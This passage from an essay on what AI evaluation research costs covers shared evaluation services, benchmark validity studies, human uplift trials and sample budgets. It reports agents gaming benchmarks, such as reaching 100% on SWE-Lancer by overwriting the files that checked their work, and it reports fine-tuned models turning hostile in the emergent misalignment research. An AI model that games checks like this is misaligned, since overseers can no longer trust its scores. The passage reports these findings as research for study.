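So cost is a weak objection, at least for ordinary tests of released models. A better objection is that a faulty task or an unsuitable scaffold would affect every paper that used the service's records. HAL showed that the best scaffold can differ from model to model. Running every test with two scaffolds would catch some of these errors and cost another $660,000. Some funding would still have to go to independent teams that choose their own tasks, because otherwise nobody could notice when the official tasks had stopped measuring anything useful.

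Political direction is a more serious problem. Services like CAISI can stop publishing when an administration's priorities change, which makes them a poor foundation for other people's research. Governments could reduce this risk by giving a multi-year grant to a university or group of universities, under a contract that requires publication on a fixed schedule. NSF already supports the National Deep Inference Fabric in a similar way. Funding from several countries would also help, because the service could then continue if one government withdrew.

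The New York Times reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. This secrecy is partly justified, because publishing a transcript of a successful attack could help criminals, and any published transcript can leak a test's answers. Records of how agents fix software bugs don't carry the risk of helping criminals, and the service could publish them when it retires a task. It would need to keep some tasks private and budget for replacing the published ones.

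Secrecy also makes it harder to hold a public evaluator to account. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. If members of Parliament wait that long, a doctoral student without a formal right to an evaluation log may be unable to get one.

Voluntary access would limit the service less than it limits AISI, because the service would need only paid accounts and written permission to publish to test released models. A developer could still withdraw a model, as happened with Fable 5. A developer might also recognise the service's account and treat its requests differently, so staff should compare some results with runs by ordinary customers.

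For unreleased models, the service would again need the developers' permission. Bengio and colleagues found early in 2026 that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were starting to make it a legal requirement. The European Commission could use its powers to get access, but the AI Act also requires it to protect trade secrets, so the full records might never reach outside researchers. A shared service would therefore work best for models already on sale, where $2 million a year would fund a lot of evaluation.

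## Which evaluation questions need lab-scale resources

Some evaluation questions are too expensive to study without a lab's resources, and others require access that only a developer can give. A team can usually find out which problem it has before applying for funding by asking five things about its question.

1. Does it concern the best a model can do, or its score at a stated budget? A score at a stated budget costs whatever the runs cost. Finding a model's best takes larger token budgets, several scaffolds and often fine-tuning, and failing to find an ability is still weak evidence that the model lacks it.
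2. Has the developer released the model? If not, the team needs an invitation.
3. Do a closed model's weights have to change? If so, the team needs a fine-tuning service that the developer sells, or a special agreement. If an open-weight model would answer the question, rented GPUs are enough.
4. Does the study need people as subjects? Someone then has to recruit, pay and supervise them, which can take months.
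5. Does the answer lose value if it comes months late? If so, the team needs its tasks, staff and money in place before the model comes out.

A well-funded nonprofit can handle large token budgets, human subjects and deadlines, but it can't buy an unreleased model or permission to retrain a closed model that the developer doesn't offer for fine-tuning.

Narrowing a question can make it much cheaper to answer. There is no obvious limit on the cost of answering "Can AI do an accountant's job?", but answering "How many of these 100 bookkeeping tasks does GPT-6.2 Astra finish with 5 million tokens each?" costs about $980 in model usage at the prices used earlier. The team then has to report the narrower result without presenting it as an answer to the broader question.

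### What small budgets have found

Some of the evaluation questions that need the fewest resources are about the tests themselves. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked whether language model benchmarks measure what their builders say they measure, a property called construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model, to narrow these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

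Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Many benchmarks also reused convenient material, which can make them unrepresentative. For example, a mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so scores on it are weak evidence of how well a model handles large numbers. Two reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

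Bean and colleagues gave no total cost, but they needed far more labour than computing. If each of the 522 papers took 90 minutes to read and assess, one person would need about 20 weeks to get through them. Scholarships and research grants supported many of the authors. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether scores on 56 benchmarks agree with scores on tests of the same ability and differ from scores on tests of other abilities.

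In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 17 benchmarks to develop a checklist for finding faults in agent tests, then applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent might pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it. Seven had scoring that could misjudge the result, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

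In their best-known example, an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. In the tasks it would pass, the user requests something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct response leaves the airline's database unchanged, and so does an agent that never responds. Kapoor and colleagues paid $52.78 to run GPT-5 on the 50 airline tasks, and it scored 30%. At least seven of their 14 evaluations on this benchmark scored below 38%.

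An agent that does nothing uses no tokens, so the test was almost free. In another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the files that checked its work. Faults can also lower scores. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which made one agent look 28 percentage points worse than it was.

The model usage cost little, but the paper has 25 authors, including people at Amazon and AISI, and the team had donated computing and support from Open Philanthropy.

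Small teams can also discover new behaviour in models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. They also found the effect in open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Two rented H100s, at $120 a day, are enough to fine-tune a model of that size with LoRA.

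Other researchers could then study the effect without OpenAI's help. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport on 168 prompts about other subjects, with eight answers per prompt. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. The GPT-4o experiment, however, was possible only because OpenAI sold fine-tuning for that model.

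Cost had a clearer effect on *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which looked for cases where an agent found the answer to a test question online. Most of the experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, a cheap, publicly available agent that records every search. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent found a page containing the answer nearly a quarter of the time.

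The researchers tested only three commercial agents, on 100 questions each, because testing more would have taken too much money and time. For 60 of the 100 questions, Google's Gemini agent visited pages containing both the question and its answer. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers could have raised its score only slightly. The researchers also couldn't see the commercial agents' full search records, and a larger budget wouldn't have fixed that.

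Wang and colleagues estimated that contamination raised scores by up to 4 percentage points. They based this on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and assumed that the questions with and without signs of contamination were equally hard. They detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149, which could account for at most 2 points.

### Whether cheap criticism only follows expensive work

Much of this research examines tests that other people built. One objection is that this kind of criticism can only come after larger teams have produced data to check, and that checking an old benchmark doesn't show what the newest model can do.

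A dispute over Chatbot Arena is a good test of this objection. On that website, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Providers could test several versions this way and publish a score only for the one they chose to release.

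Most of the comparisons were already public, and the evidence of private testing came from only 5,800 comparisons that the researchers collected from the site. But they also used private data from Cohere, an AI developer that employs many of them and competes on the leaderboard. They also used Cohere's models in an experiment on the site, in which two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069.

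LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error margins of about 20 points overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but a provider that keeps only its highest score benefits from noise. With 20-point margins, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the much larger gains in the researchers' simulation depended on their own choice of spread between models.

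LMArena nevertheless planned to state explicitly that every provider could test multiple variants, and to mark which models it had retired. If a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena would label the released model's score provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. It did not accept the recommendation to publish every private score.

The objection is right that this work depended on a larger evaluation and came after people had already relied on the scores. But the criticism led the operator to plan changes to an evaluation built on millions of votes. Zhu and colleagues had a more direct effect, as their corrections to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, cut overestimated performance by 33 percentage points. And Betley and colleagues' discovery didn't depend on anyone else's evaluation results. Criticism done on a small budget is a poor way to get early warning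 about a new model, but it can be the best way to find out whether the score from an expensive evaluation is meaningful.

### Experiments with people

Many evaluation questions are about what people can do with a model's help, which benchmarks of the model alone don't measure. The strongest evidence on these questions comes from randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign people or tasks to a condition with or without AI.

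*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run at METR. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

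The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid participants $150 an hour, which comes to about $74,000 in total. That excludes the cost of recruiting them, analysing the results and labelling 143 hours of screen recordings.

A later attempt ran into difficulties besides money. In February, METR (2026) said its new data gave an unreliable measure of how much AI helped. More programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which affected who joined, and it couldn't measure time reliably when people ran several agents at once. METR thought programmers probably benefited more from AI by then than they had in early 2025, but it couldn't tell from the experiment how much more.

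Surveys avoid these problems and cost much less. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But the programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower, so surveys are weak evidence of the size of the effect.

Laboratory trials are much more expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both groups attempted tasks that represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

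Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The group with AI generally got further through the individual steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a moderate reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, reliably detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 320 people per group by the power formula given earlier, about four times as many as the trial had.

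The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to METR (2026), which considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore suggests regular trials, perhaps twice a year, to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers use at each release. A benchmark isn't always cheaper than a trial, though, since METR estimates that LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million.

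Computer-based trials can avoid the cost of a laboratory, but they don't test hands-on skills such as keeping cells alive. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems and found that AI helped substantially. Participants in the laboratory trial, however, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### What is expensive and what needs a developer

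A foundation could pay for another laboratory trial, but it couldn't reproduce the same conditions alone. Hong and colleagues used models without their safety classifiers, and removing these from a closed model normally requires the developer's agreement. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' association, helped fund the trial and had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but funders had no authority over the trial's design.

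Without that cooperation, a team could study the filtered products that customers get, or give participants an open-weight model. Both trials would be useful, but neither would show how much the unfiltered closed models could help.

Some questions can't be answered by testing. Reuel and colleagues found that only developers can report authoritatively on training data, the labour behind content moderation, and the infrastructure a model uses. In interviews, developers said such disclosures were a low priority unless they affected sales or legal compliance. Regulation or customer pressure would therefore probably produce more disclosure than a larger research grant would.

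The table applies these distinctions to ten questions. The money figures exclude staff pay, except for the laboratory trial, and the model costs are based on the earlier worked example. The times and most of the staff figures are rough estimates.

| Question | Money | Staff | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do benchmark papers define what they measure? | Under $1,000 | About 20 weeks of expert reading | Published papers | Under a year |
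| Can an agent pass a test without doing the task? | Under $1,000 | One person | Public tasks and scoring code | 1–2 months |
| Is one agent 10 points better than another at 5 million tokens per task? | About $5,700 | 8 weeks | Ordinary API accounts | 2–3 months |
| How often does an agent succeed eight times out of eight on 100 tasks? | About $5,400 | 8 weeks | Ordinary API account | 2–3 months |
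| What could someone make an open-weight model do by retraining it? | $5,000–$50,000 | 1–2 engineers | Downloaded weights | 3–6 months |
| How much can a released model do with 50 million tokens per task? | Up to $14,500 per 100 tasks and scaffold | 2–3 engineers | API, unless filters interfere | About 3 months |
| Does AI speed up experienced programmers? | About $74,000 in participants' pay | Several researchers | People willing to work without AI | 6–12 months |
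| Does unfiltered AI help novices in a laboratory? | $1.9 million | 4 people for over a year | A laboratory and developers' agreement | Over a year |
| Does an unreleased model have a dangerous ability? | $14,500 or more, unless the developer gives free tokens | A specialist team | The developer's invitation | Days to weeks |
| Did a closed model train on the test questions? | Money can't settle it | A few researchers | The developer's training data | Depends on the developer |

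### What three teams could do in a year

A doctoral student with $5,000, whose salary comes from elsewhere, could investigate whether a popular 100-task agent benchmark deserves its reputation. Checking whether an agent can pass by doing nothing would be free. The rest of the budget could cover:

- $145 for ten rehearsals on GPT-6 Luna;
- $1,495 to run GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro once each;
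- up to $980 to rerun ten of Astra's failures with 50 million tokens;
- $1,920 for two experts to spend a day each checking suspicious tasks.

That leaves $460 for mistakes. With 100 tasks, the student could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more between two models. This wouldn't be enough to rank models with similar scores, but the student could still find that a third of the tasks were faulty.

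A university group with $100,000 could spend $75,000 on an engineer for half a year to collect and repair 400 tasks from public benchmarks. Running the same three models once on all 400 tasks would cost about $6,000 and would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about 7 points between models. For another $4,000, the group could measure how often each model succeeds in all eight attempts at a task, using 100 of the tasks, if it stopped repeating a task after the first failure. Five days of fine-tuning a trillion-parameter open-weight model with LoRA would cost about $7,500. That would leave about $7,500 in reserve, before university overheads.

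A team with $100,000 couldn't also afford to repeat METR's trial with programmers. Paying participants at the original rate would take $74,000 and leave only $26,000 for the people running the study. A smaller trial might work as a pilot, but it would probably be too imprecise to settle whether AI helps.

A nonprofit with $3 million could keep its own benchmark up to date and test 12 new models a year for about $1.5 million. That includes the staff and human attempts in the continuous programme costed earlier, plus $27,550 of usage for each model. Another $750,000 would pay for a trial, including four staff for a year and 1,000 hours of programmers' time at $150 an hour. The remaining $750,000 could cover offices, security, legal advice and unexpected price rises.

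If the nonprofit instead spent $1.9 million on a laboratory trial, the remaining $1.1 million wouldn't quite cover the staff and human attempts needed for continuous testing, so it would have to test fewer models or raise more money. It would still need an invitation to test an unreleased model, but with its tasks and engineers already in place, it could start the week the invitation arrived.
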